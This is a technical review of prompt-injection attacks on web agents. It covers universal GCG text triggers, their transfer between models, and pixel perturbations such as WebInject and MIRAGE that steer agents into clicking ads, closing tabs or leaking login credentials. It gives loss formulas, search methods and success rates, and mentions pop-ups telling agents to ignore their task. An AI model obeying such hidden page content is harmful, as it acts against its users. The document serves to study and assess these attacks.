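The attacker has to put the trigger on the page before the user arrives and usually can't know what the user will ask for. The request is part of *x*<sub>pre</sub>, so it affects the loss. A trigger computed for "find the cheapest fern" may do nothing when the user wants to track an order.

The universal version of the search looks for one trigger that works in *n* different contexts, by minimising the sum of the losses:

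$$\min_{x_{trig}}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\left(y_{targ}\mid x^{i}_{pre}\,\|\,x_{trig}\,\|\,x^{i}_{post}\right)$$

Each context *i* is a complete prompt with its own user request, and all contexts share the same target action and trigger.

Because the formula adds up logarithms, it adds a large penalty if a trigger fails completely in any one context. Suppose the attacker tries two triggers on three requests. The first gives the target action a probability of 90% for two requests and 0.1% for the third. Its losses are 0.11, 0.11 and 6.91, or 7.13 in total. The second reaches only 50% for each request, but its total loss is 3 × 0.69 = 2.07. The search ranks the second trigger higher even though the first has the higher average probability. An attacker who doesn't know the user's request would often also want a trigger with a reasonable chance of working on every user.

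The sum covers only the requests that the attacker thought of, so the trigger has to be tested on requests not used in the search to see whether it generalizes.

Zou and colleagues found it better to add contexts gradually. Their program begins with one context and adds the next only when the current trigger works on all the earlier ones. Johnson and colleagues started from an existing GCG program that handled a single prompt and extended it to handle many.

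### Five real websites

Johnson and colleagues chose a different target action for each of five websites:

| Website | Target action | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| chess.com | Report that the task is infeasible, with a message about cheating | The site, to stop agents from playing for people |
| A game about binary numbers | Click a link to a blog | The site, to get more readers |
| City Brew Tours | Click a banner advertisement | An advertiser, perhaps with malware behind the link |
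| Norway's mission to the UN | Click a link to the mission's Twitter page | Someone who wants more followers |
| Google Translate | Close the tab | The site, to turn away automated visitors |

In the first experiment, each trigger had to work for only one request on one site. The researchers report that they consistently found one, typically in several hours. They then tried to speed up the search, averaging the times over ten requests per site. With 128 trials per round, the search took less than three hours on average. When the starting text already included the target action, it reliably took less than an hour and sometimes less than ten minutes. Longer triggers, shortlists of a different size and another loss function made no clear difference.

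The second experiment is closer to a real attack because the researchers computed each trigger without knowing the requests it would be tested on. For each site, Johnson and colleagues optimised one trigger over 25 user goals and tested it on 200 others. The lowest ASR was 0.83, on the City Brew Tours page, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

These rates are high, but the experiment was narrow. The City Brew Tours trigger was optimised and tested on a single page, and the 25 contexts differed only in the user's goal. On a live site the page changes too, and an attacker who places an advertisement on many sites needs a trigger that works on all of them.

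Johnson and colleagues also report results for only one trigger per site. GCG makes random choices, so two searches with identical settings can produce triggers of very different quality. The 200 tests measure how well one trigger handled different requests, but not how often a new search would find an equally good one.

The definition of success also leaves some doubt, because it requires only a valid call to the target function. For three of the five sites that function is `click`, which the agent would often call anyway, and the definition doesn't quite rule out counting a click on the wrong link. The exact-match rate avoids this problem, but it was considerably lower on chess.com, mostly because of quotation marks.

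The study didn't compare its trigger with a plain English instruction in the same place, so it can't show how much of the success came from the gradient search. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 might have followed a well-written instruction quite often. Other researchers have reached high success rates without gradients. Guo and colleagues also didn't know the user's task, and their false login message succeeded in 79% of trials on average across different web agent designs, though the message was visible and they controlled the whole page.

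Johnson and colleagues suggest hiding the computed string in a link address, in transparent text or in an element hidden by a style sheet. However, a trigger hidden with `display:none` would normally never reach the model.

### Login pages

The third experiment reversed the conditions. The attacker knew the agent's general task, logging in, but not which site it would use. The malicious browser extension described earlier would insert a trigger that made the agent send the username and password to an outside party. Johnson and colleagues copied real login pages from forums and social media sites and added a pop-up box containing the trigger, to stand in for the extension.

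The trigger caused a leak on seven of the eight pages used to optimise it. On six of eleven other pages, the agent gave away at least the username or the password, and on three of those six it gave away both.

Eleven pages are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61% for a full leak, and from 23% to 83% for a leak of at least one of the two. The trigger seems to have depended partly on the pages used in the search, since it worked on nearly all of those and on only about half of the others. Eight pages may not have been varied enough, but Johnson and colleagues didn't test whether more would help.

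As with EIA, the attacker may not need the agent, because many extensions can read what appears in a form. The login experiment is more useful for showing that one string can sometimes work across many websites.

### Where the triggers fail

Johnson and colleagues looked at the cases in which their universal triggers had failed and found two common kinds.

Some attacks failed because the user's request had one obvious answer, such as following City Brew Tours on Twitter or clicking a logo to return to the homepage. The model was already very likely to write the correct action, and the trigger couldn't overcome that. Vague requests with several plausible actions are probably easier to attack.

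In other failures, the model opened with reasoning, such as "To achieve the goal of...", instead of the target action. BrowserGym's prompt suggests reasoning before choosing an action. The researchers found no connection between these failures and particular requests.

This second weakness could matter more with newer models, many of which generate a long chain of reasoning before they act. The formula above favours triggers that make the target action the first thing the model writes. If several hundred words of reasoning come first, the attacker has to influence an action that follows text the model hasn't written yet. Hofer and colleagues optimised triggers on a small Qwen3 model and tried them on two versions of a much larger one. Their universal triggers succeeded in 29.6% of trials with the ordinary version and 22.3% with the version that reasons at length, so reasoning seems to have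 made the attack slightly less successful.

The trigger also depends on the agent's exact syntax. It makes the model write `click('551')`, which helps the attacker only if the software's click function is named `click` and the advertisement is numbered 551, a number that can change with the page. Johnson and colleagues suggest that makers of web agents could exploit this by regularly renaming the actions and not disclosing which model they use. That would make a precomputed trigger less reliable, but it wouldn't do much to protect open-source agents, whose code anyone can read.

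Hofer and colleagues avoided some of this dependence. They found that an exact tool call was a poor target for GCG because the format uses many tokens and a single mistake makes the call fail. A sentence describing the model's next action worked better as a target, and the agents in their study then generated the correct call on their own.

### Do triggers transfer to other models?

Johnson and colleagues' universal triggers didn't work on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B-Instruct, two other small open models. This is a serious limitation, because outsiders can't compute gradients for the leading commercial models. The researchers didn't test a workaround, but they suggest that an attacker could optimise a trigger on several models at once, as Zou and colleagues had done.

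In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised strings on open models and tested them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to about 87% of the requests, GPT-4 to about half, and Claude 2 to only 2%. In those figures, a request counted as a success if any of several strings worked. A single string optimised on four models at once succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 29% with GPT-4, which is probably a better guide to what one trigger on a page could do. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were unusually easy targets because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

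As the search went on, the trigger transferred better to other models at first and then worse, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The later changes apparently exploited peculiarities of the open models that the others didn't share.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim that triggers transfer between models on 13 open models. They repeated the search with the same combinations of models and got inconsistent results. Transfer was worst to models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, a common form of safety training. On three of these models, the triggers did not increase harmful answers. Triggers for Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't transfer to the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat. Optimising on both models at once was also unreliable, and two of the three resulting triggers failed on the models used in the search.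 They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

These results concern jailbreaks, which may be harder than redirecting a web agent. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse. Nobody trains a model to refuse to click on links, so a trigger on a web page might have less to overcome. But it has to produce one exact action rather than any harmful answer. The few direct tests on web agents agree with the jailbreak results. Johnson and colleagues found no transfer, and the GCG triggers in the AdvAgent study, which were computed on a different model from the one attacked, scored zero.

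### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the BrowserGym experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The high success rates on real websites therefore come from one research group's tests of one small model, which Meta released in July 2024.

The closest work is by Hofer and colleagues, who ran GCG on models from 2025 in AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle email, bank transfers, travel bookings and workplace chat. These agents call software tools instead of reading web pages, but the trigger is still inside content that the agent retrieves. The researchers made 80 pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker goal. An attack succeeded only if the environment showed afterwards that the agent had done what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email to the right address.

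Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of trials when the attacker knew the user's task and 24.1% with a universal trigger. These rates are far below the 83% on the City Brew Tours page, but the task was harder. Johnson and colleagues needed one short action on one fixed page. Hofer and colleagues placed the computed tokens around a readable statement of the attacker's goal, and their universal version had to work with many different goals in several kinds of software. The agent also had to fill in every detail of the tool call correctly. These differences could easily explain the gap, so the results don't show that newer models are harder to attack on web pages.

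The transfer results are more informative. Hofer and colleagues took triggers that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models without further optimisation:

| Model | Trigger for a known task | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
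| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

The first row is higher than the overall results because the researchers selected cases in which the trigger had already worked. The triggers kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost sixty times larger, but they nearly always failed on models outside it, including the commercial models in the table. If a company runs its agent on a large open model, an attacker might therefore succeed by computing the trigger on a small model from the same family.

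### How much does the gradient contribute?

Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that picks replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient. It still computes the real loss of each candidate and keeps the best one. On two of the four kinds of software, this version succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with about 25% for normal GCG.

The difference may be chance, but the gradient clearly wasn't much help. In the toy example, random choice would sometimes have tested "quick", which the gradient had ruled out. With real models, the gradient may predict the effect of a full replacement so poorly that the shortlist is little better than a random one, and most of the progress comes from testing the candidates. That would fit Johnson and colleagues' finding that the size of the shortlist had no clear effect on search time. Random replacement still requires the probability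 of the target answer, so it doesn't help an attacker who can see only the model's text.

Such an attacker could instead use Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs only black-box access. One language model writes injections in ordinary language, a second scores the agent's response, and the first then revises the most promising attempts. When Hofer and colleagues compared TAP with GCG, TAP with GPT-5 as the writer succeeded in about 45% of trials against Qwen3-4B, nearly twice GCG's rate. A universal GCG search over 18 pairs of tasks took about 22 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor for data centres, while TAP took about two and a half hours. GCG took only about an hour and a half when the attacker knew the task. Johnson and colleagues' reported search times are also for single requests, so their universal triggers probably took longer.

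GPT-5 itself resisted both methods fairly well. TAP succeeded against it in just under 5% of trials, although the universal version succeeded at least once for 30% of the task pairs. At these rates, an attacker whose page receives thousands of visits could still do a lot of damage.

Standard GCG is also no longer the strongest search of its kind. *Claudini* (2026) compares attack algorithms on five open models and reports an average final loss of 4.43 for GCG and 3.23 for one of its successors. Careful tuning lowered GCG's loss to 3.26, so some of its poor results in other studies may come from its settings rather than the method.

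A failed GCG attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that a universal trigger from standard GCG never succeeded against a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist prompt injection, even with a larger budget. A variant called Checkpoint-GCG, which works through saved intermediate versions of the model, found a universal trigger that succeeded on the first attempt in 75.3% of cases. Few real attackers would have those intermediate versions, but the result shows that a working trigger existed and standard GCG failed to find it.

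## How can small pixel changes in a page survive rendering and steer the agent?

GCG's gradients are unreliable partly because GCG has to replace whole words. Gradients work better on pixels. A program can raise a colour value, which is a whole number from 0 to 255, by a single unit, and the gradient usually predicts the effect of such a small change fairly well.

A page also contains far more colour values than words. A browser window of 1024 by 768 pixels has about 2.36 million colour values. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives the target action a probability of 0.05%, which is a loss of 7.6, and that moving one colour value by one unit in the right direction lowers the loss by 0.0000002 on average. If the program moves every value by 16 units, the estimated drop is 2.36 million × 16 × 0.0000002, or about 7.55, which would leave a loss of 0.05 and a probability of 95%. The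 estimate may be wrong over the full 16 units, so the program takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

Researchers call a set of small pixel changes a perturbation. An attacker can normally change only the page, not the screenshot sent to the model, and the colour values change again between the two. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), first posted as EnvInjection, presents a way to compute perturbations that still work after these changes.

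### From the page to the model

A colour value goes through five steps:

1. The browser computes the layout and paints the page, which gives every pixel a raw value for red, green and blue.
2. The computer converts the raw values using the monitor's colour profile.
3. The agent's software takes a screenshot, which contains the converted values.
4. The software resizes the screenshot to fit the model's input.
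5. The model cuts the resized image into patches and processes them with the text.

The first step depends on the monitor, because a larger screen can fit a larger window. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the page filled 3200 by 1556 pixels on a 24-inch iMac and 3840 by 1916 on a 27-inch LG monitor.

The same numbers produce different colours on different screens. Colour profiles, which follow a standard published by the International Color Consortium (ICC), are meant to make colours from one device look much the same on others. As IBM's *ICC Profiles* explains, each profile relates a device's own values to a common colour space that doesn't depend on any device. The computer can translate the page's colours into that space and then into values for the monitor.

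Web pages mostly use a colour space called sRGB, while many Apple screens use a wider one called Display P3. The standard conversion to Display P3 turns a strong red with sRGB values of (200, 40, 40) for red, green and blue into about (184, 56, 49). If an attacker raises the red value in the page by 16, to (216, 40, 40), the converted pixel is about (199, 59, 51). A change of (16, 0, 0) in the page therefore becomes a change of about (15, 3, 2) in the screenshot.

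Resizing can remove a change altogether. If the agent's software shrinks the LG window to a quarter of its width and height, each pixel in the smaller image might be the average of a 4-by-4 block. Suppose all 16 pixels in a block have a red value of 200. If the attacker raises eight by 16 and lowers the other eight by 16, the average is still 200 and the change doesn't reach the model. Raising 12 and lowering four gives an average of 208, and raising all 16 gives 216.

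Because screenshots of large windows are shrunk, a perturbation for them needs some patterns coarser than single pixels, which people probably notice more easily. Shrinking can also reveal text that was illegible at full size, and other attacks exploit this.

### Perturbations computed on the screenshot

The simplest approach is to compute a perturbation for a screenshot of the page and add it unchanged to the page's raw values. Earlier attacks on screenshots computed their perturbations this way, without accounting for the colour conversion.

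The perturbation then goes through the conversion along with the rest of the page. In the Display P3 example, the attacker wanted to raise the red value in the screenshot by 16 without changing green or blue, but those values changed too. The error depends on the pixel's original colour, so the attacker can't correct it by making the whole perturbation a little stronger. Similar errors affect millions of values that the search had adjusted to work together.

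When Wang and colleagues tried this, the success rate was zero for all five models and all ten sets of pages. That is surprisingly low, since (15, 3, 2) preserves most of a change of (16, 0, 0). Part of the explanation may be that an attack succeeded only if the agent output the exact target action, which was usually a click at particular coordinates. If a distorted perturbation moved the click a few pixels to the side, the attack counted as a failure.

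### What WebInject optimises

WebInject assumes a powerful attacker who can edit the page's source code and has white-box access to the agent's model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be realistic for highly trusted sites such as Amazon. The owner of a malicious site could edit its code, as could someone who has hacked into another person's site.

Even this attacker doesn't know everything about the model's input. Users word their requests differently and have different monitors. The input also includes the action history, a list of what the agent has done so far, which the attacker can't predict. WebInject therefore looks for one perturbation that works for a range of requests, monitors and histories:

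$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{p}\sum_{d}\sum_{H}-\log P_\theta\left(a^{*}\mid p,\;r\left(M_d(I_d+\delta)\right),\;H\right)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here *I*<sub>d</sub> contains the page's raw colour values on monitor *d*, and δ is the perturbation. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the colour conversion for that monitor and *r* is the resizing. The model, with weights θ, receives the result along with the request *p* and the history *H*, and *a*\* is the target action. The loss has the same form as the loss for a universal GCG trigger.

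The condition on the right limits how much any single colour value can change. Wang and colleagues normally set this limit, ε, to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A perturbation meant to work on several monitors can use only the part of the window that all of them share. For the iMac and the LG monitor, this would be 3200 by 1556 pixels, about two thirds of the LG window.

### A neural network that imitates the colour conversion

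To lower the loss, the program must calculate how the loss depends on each raw pixel value in the page. It works backwards from the model's answer through the resizing and the colour conversion, multiplying the slopes of all the steps.

The colour conversion interrupts this calculation because ordinary colour software returns converted values but no gradients. Measuring the slope directly wouldn't help much, because the software rounds its results to whole numbers. A tiny increase in the input usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, so the measured slope is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the input.

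Wang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the conversion. For each monitor, they collected 16,240 pairs of inputs and outputs from the pages in their study and trained the network to predict the converted values from the raw ones. Gradients can pass through the network because its operations have known slopes.

In the earlier example of a red pixel on a Display P3 screen, raising the pixel's red value in the page by one unit raises the red value in the screenshot by about 0.92. If the software averages blocks of 16 pixels, the corresponding value in the model's input rises by a sixteenth of that. If raising this input value by one unit would lower the loss by 0.002, the slope of the loss with respect to the page's red value is 0.92 × 1/16 × (−0.002), or about −0.0001, ignoring the small changes in green and blue. Because the slope is negative, the program makes the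 pixel redder to lower the loss.

The imitation can be imperfect because the program uses it only to choose the direction of each step. Wang and colleagues measured the success rate with the real conversion.

An attacker may not always need a neural network. For a simple profile such as Display P3, they could probably write the conversion as a smooth formula and leave out the rounding. Han and colleagues took a similar approach to resizing in their single-image attack. The agents' usual image software didn't preserve gradients, so the researchers rewrote the resizing and patch division in a form that did.

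### Projected gradient descent on one pixel

WebInject searches with projected gradient descent (PGD). Gradient descent means moving each value in the direction that lowers the loss. "Projected" means that the program then cuts the change back to the set limit. In its most common form, each round computes:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L})\right)$$

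The gradient ∇<sub>δ</sub>ℒ contains one slope for every colour value. This form uses only the sign of each slope, so every value moves up or down by the same step size α. The function Π<sub>ε</sub> reduces any change larger than ε to ε.

Suppose a colour value in the page starts at 200 and the limit is 16, so it may move only between 184 and 216. With a step size of 6 and made-up slopes, four rounds might look like this:

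| Round | Value before | Slope of the loss | After the step | After the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −0.0003 | 206 | 206 |
| 2 | 206 | −0.0002 | 212 | 212 |
| 3 | 212 | −0.0001 | 218 | 216 |
| 4 | 216 | 0.0001 | 210 | 210 |

In the first three rounds the slope is negative, so a higher value lowers the loss and the program raises it. The third step would take the value to 218, but the limit holds it at 216. By the fourth round, changes to millions of other values have made the slope positive, so the program lowers the value. The program always measures the limit from the original 200, so the change can't exceed 16 however many rounds it runs.

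Colour values must also stay between 0 and 255. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255, and on a pure white background every change darkens the pixel.

PGD changes all the values in each round, while GCG changes only one token. Each PGD round needs only one forward and one backward pass for every combination of request, monitor and history in the sum. Wang and colleagues ran 2,500 rounds.

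Once the search is finished, code in the page redraws its pixels with the perturbation added, and people can still use the page normally.

### Tests on five open models

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five open vision-language models with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters. One of them, UI-TARS, was built for operating graphical interfaces. The test pages covered blogs, shops, education sites, healthcare sites and personal portfolios. For each category, the researchers downloaded real pages and had GPT-4-Turbo generate another 100, which gave them ten datasets.

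They also generated ten plausible user requests for each page. The target action was usually a click at a random point in the window. They fitted each perturbation to one combination of page, request and target action using ten made-up action histories, then tested it with ten others. An attack counted as successful only if the model output the exact target action.

They compared WebInject with visible pop-ups, which contained a written instruction, something to attract the agent's attention and a banner at the target coordinates. Some gave the instruction plainly. Others told the model to ignore its earlier task, falsely stated that the task was finished, or combined these tricks. The table gives the average ASR over the ten datasets, with the most successful type of pop-up for each model:

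| Model | Best pop-up | Perturbation that ignores the colour conversion | WebInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 14.7% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 | 9.5% | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 10.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% |

WebInject had to make the model output the exact coordinates, a stricter requirement than in the pop-up attacks, which succeeded if the agent clicked on the banner. An agent could hardly output those coordinates by chance, so the perturbation must have controlled the answer.

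The comparison is weaker evidence about whether pixels work better than text, because Wang and colleagues optimised the perturbations for each model but not the wording of the pop-ups. AdvAgent's optimised text strings did about as well against GPT-4V as WebInject did here. The agent and tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but optimisation probably accounts for a lot of WebInject's advantage.

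WebInject could also make the agent take other actions. On the generated blog pages, with Phi-4 as the model, the researchers tried nine, including scrolling, dragging, pressing a key combination, typing a harmful search query and declaring the task finished. The attack success rate was between 97.6% and 99.3% for each.

These other actions may be more useful to an attacker than the clicks. A click at a random point often lands on a blank part of the page and does nothing, and an attacker who controls the page's code can already open a different page without the agent's help. But an agent that controls the keyboard may be able to press shortcuts that the browser or operating system responds to, which a script in the page normally can't do. The agent can also end the user's task early by declaring it complete, which a script can't do either.

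### The pixel limit and the number of monitors

Wang and colleagues varied the pixel limit from 4 to 32. The success rate rose with the limit and came close to 100% at the upper end. A higher limit lets the search consider larger perturbations, but these are easier to see.

Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only one image in a shopping page. Their average ASR was 73.2% with a limit of 8, 93.8% with a limit of 16 and 98.9% with a limit of 32. Halving the usual limit from 16 to 8 lowered it by about 21 percentage points, while doubling the limit raised it by only about five. These figures don't apply to WebInject, which can spread its changes over a much larger area.

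The results in the table of models are for a single monitor, the 27-inch LG, and the researchers computed the perturbations specifically for it. They then extended the attack to as many as five monitors, two of which they simulated from published colour profiles. The ASR fell slightly as the number of monitors grew, which they attribute to the smaller area that the windows share. Each additional colour conversion probably makes the search harder too.

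It makes sense for an attacker to accept this small loss to reach more users. But the measured rate is an average over the monitors included in the search, so it doesn't apply to a user with a different monitor. The researchers also set the browser window to match the monitor's size. A smaller window or a different zoom level would change how the page's pixels line up with the perturbation.

### Screenshots without a monitor profile

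Some agents may never apply the colour conversion that WebInject is designed to survive. Many run in automated browsers, sometimes on a server without a monitor, and developers of such browsers have good reasons to keep colours independent of the screen.

Chromium's *color*, a change to the browser's own tests, made the tests ignore the monitor's color profile and always use sRGB, because the results had depended on which monitor was connected. In *Perma TEST-UNEXPECTED-FAIL Firefox Browser Page ElementHandle.screenshot should take into account padding*, a bug report about automated tests in Firefox, a developer warns that screenshots would no longer be in sRGB if the display had another profile, and has the software save them in sRGB anyway.

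Both decisions show that the same page can produce different screenshots depending on how the software captures it, but they are old decisions about testing software and don't show what any particular agent does in 2026. If an agent's software always uses sRGB, the raw values of an ordinary page may reach the screenshot almost unchanged. A perturbation fitted to the LG monitor's profile might then fail, because it would go through a different conversion from the one it was made for. The simpler approach of computing the perturbation on the screenshot might work after all.

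The attacker could account for this by adding the automated browser to the sum as another monitor. Wang and colleagues didn't include an automated browser among their five test monitors, so the effect on the success rate is unknown. The colour conversion probably matters most for agents that run on the user's own computer and capture the screen.

### One page, one request, one action

The main tests used the same page, request, monitor and target action as the search, and changed only the action history. The rates of 96% to 97.5% therefore apply to an attacker who has guessed the user's exact words.

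To relax this condition, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rephrase each request and tested the original perturbations with the new wording. The ASR ranged from 87.1% to 95.9% across the models and datasets, averaging about 94% on the generated pages and 90% on the real ones. Rephrasing raised the failure rate from about 3% to about 8%.

Rephrasing a request doesn't change its goal, so this test doesn't cover visitors who want something else. The formula lets the attacker include many different requests, but the published tests used one at a time. The evidence is stronger for text, since Johnson and colleagues tested their universal triggers on new goals. The request would be easier for an attacker to guess on a page with a single purpose, such as a login page.

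The action histories are another weakness of the tests. Wang and colleagues generated each one as a random series of three to five actions because real histories are difficult to collect. They argue that this is reasonable because the test histories were not part of the search and real interactions are hard to predict. But both sets came from the same random process, and real histories look different. An agent that has just searched for ferns and opened a product page has a history that fits the user's request. Such a history could make the correct next action more likely and the target action less likely, but the experiment can't determine whether it does.

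The tests also covered only one action at a time, so they don't show how often an agent would notice a wrong click and return to its task.

### Models the attacker can't inspect

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their perturbations transfer to closed models. They explain that good transfer usually requires optimising on several models at once, which they didn't have enough computing power to do.

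Han and colleagues tested whether their own image attack transfers between models, though only open ones. Perturbations succeeded in 81.2% to 93.5% of trials on close relatives of the model used to find them, such as a newer version, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. Hofer and colleagues found a similar divide with text triggers. WebInject may transfer differently because it can change a whole window instead of one image. But its target is an exact pair of coordinates, and models differ in how they resize images and format coordinates, which probably makes transfer harder.

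For now, the results apply mainly to agents that run on open models. All five models in the study were released before mid-2025, so the results don't show how current open models would respond.

### Can people see the changes?

Wang and colleagues call the attack stealthy because earlier studies generally treat pixel changes with a limit of 16 or less as hard to notice. They print examples of perturbed pages at different limits, but they base this claim on that limit rather than on a test with people.

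A limit on how much each colour value can change is a rough measure of what people notice. If two neighbouring pixels both start at 200, changing each by 16 can leave them at 184 and 216, a difference of 32. The texture in a photograph of leaves would help to hide that difference, but web pages often have large areas of plain white or grey, where even faint speckles can stand out. Visibility also depends on the screen, since individual pixels are harder to make out on a 27-inch 4K monitor than on a lower-resolution one of the same size.

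Dai and colleagues later rebuilt WebInject without the original code, and their version had lower and less consistent success rates. When people compared its screenshots with those of a competing attack, they picked WebInject's as the malicious one in 55 of 60 comparisons.

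## What can an attacker do who controls only one image on the page?

WebInject requires control of the whole page, but a trusted shopping site may have thousands of sellers and advertisers who can each upload an image without hacking the site. A dishonest seller is probably a much more common attacker than a dishonest site owner, who would risk the whole business for a few misdirected clicks.

A seller who supplies only one image has less control over the page. In the plant shop, the fern photograph contains 13% of the colour values in the window, and thumbnails on real sites are often smaller. The seller also can't run code in the page, see the user's request or choose where the picture appears.

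The content around the attacker's image also keeps changing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, searched the Chinese shopping site JD.com for "Apple" in two separate sessions. The same product picture appeared in different positions, with different products, banners and text around it. When they tested earlier image attacks under such conditions, the success rates were close to zero. Their own attack, Chameleon, optimizes the image across many versions of the page generated by a language model. It also adds a loss term that decreases as the agent's model gives more attention to the attacker's image.

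### Two forerunners

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. The attacker changes one picture that takes up less than 5% of the page's pixels. Some agents used a small open model to describe each picture in words for a large closed model. The researchers used the small model to compute a perturbation that made its description contain the attacker's text, which the large model then received as if someone had written it into the page. These agents carried out the attacker's goal in up to 67% of 200 tasks with GPT-4V and in 31% with GPT-4o. When the agent contained no open model, the researchers had to compute the perturbation on other open models and hope it would also work on the closed one. GPT-4o then followed the attacker in 19% of tasks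 when it wrote its own picture descriptions and in 10% when it had only the screenshot.

In *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's image is a desktop background or a social media post and fills about a seventh of the screen. It is designed to make the agent output a short program, for example one that opens a website, which the agent's software runs immediately. A "malicious image patch" computed for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. Patches optimised over 12 requests and 12 screenshots succeeded in 75% to 90% of trials with new requests and new screenshots under ordinary random sampling. When the agent first had to open a browser and find the social media site, the success rate on new screenshots was between 38% and 67%. These tests assumed that the attacker's post was the first one in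 the feed.

### MIRAGE: keeping the picture natural

The attack that Dai and colleagues call MIRAGE hides its changes with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. (WebMirage, described below, is a separate attack by another group.) MIRAGE works as follows:

1. It takes an ordinary picture and adds some random noise, but not enough to destroy the picture's content.
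2. The diffusion model removes the noise again in 30 small steps.
3. During these steps, the program pastes the current picture into the screenshot, runs the agent's model and computes the loss for the target action. It then shifts the picture slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. It also adds an ordinary perturbation with a limit of 16, but only to the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice it.
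5. It repeats the cycle up to five times, each time from a slightly different noisy picture.

Everything outside the attacker's region stays as it was:

$$\hat{x}=x\odot(1-M)+\hat{p}\odot M$$

Here *x* is the original screenshot and *p̂* is the altered picture. The mask *M* is 1 inside the attacker's region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

The search uses a diffusion model to make the picture look like a photograph and a loss to steer it towards the target action. Because the search tends to get stuck, Dai and colleagues add a term that pushes it towards more unusual pictures. When they gave this term too much weight, the picture deteriorated and the agent's model sometimes flagged the page as suspicious.

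A small picture can get more of the model's attention than the rest of the page combined. For each word it generates, the model computes a score for every patch of the screenshot and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The plant shop's window has 768 patches, and the photograph fills 100 of them. If all scores are equal, the photograph gets 13% of the weight. If an attacker raises the score of every patch in the photograph by 3, their weights grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, relative to the others. The photograph then gets 100 × 20.1 / (100 × 20.1 + 668), or about 75%, of the weight.

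Dai and colleagues believe MIRAGE works this way. They show a map from one model in which attention shifts towards the altered picture, but they caution that attention in these models is complicated and offer the map only as a reference. The arithmetic above is only an illustration, because a real model computes many sets of weights in many layers.

### Results for MIRAGE

The researchers tested 163 tasks from Mind2Web. On each page, they chose an area of about 300 by 300 pixels that an advertiser or seller could plausibly control. In one example, the user wants to add a series to a watchlist, and the attacker wants the agent to click a button in an advertisement.

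Dai and colleagues report an attack success rate for each of SeeAct's two stages. An attack succeeds at the first stage if a sentence in the model's answer is close enough in meaning to the target action, or names both the action and the element. It succeeds at the second only if SeeAct chooses exactly the target action and element. OpenClaw has only one stage.

| Agent and model | MIRAGE, first stage | MIRAGE, second stage | Rebuilt WebInject, first stage | Rebuilt WebInject, second stage |
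|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% | 79.1% | 75.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 70.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% | 17.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL | 97.1% | 95.6% | 59.5% | 41.7% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL | 98.5% | – | 25.8% | – |

The diffusion model improves the attack's success rate as well as its appearance. With LLaVA, the success rate fell from 95.7% to 73.6% when the researchers left out the diffusion model and only perturbed dark pixels.

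MIRAGE stays within the limited space a seller controls, but it needs the complete screenshot and the user's request. A real seller would have to guess what the user will ask and what the rest of the page will look like. The search also takes about an hour for each attack. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE is less successful if the agent uses a different screen resolution. They suggest including several resolutions in the search, but did not test this.

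### The rebuilt WebInject

In its original tests, WebInject succeeded at least 96% of the time against Phi-4, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Dai and colleagues tested their version of the attack on models from the same three families. They let it change the whole screenshot and ran it for twice as many rounds, but it succeeded only 81.6%, 34.4% and 59.5% of the time in SeeAct's first stage, and much less often in the second.

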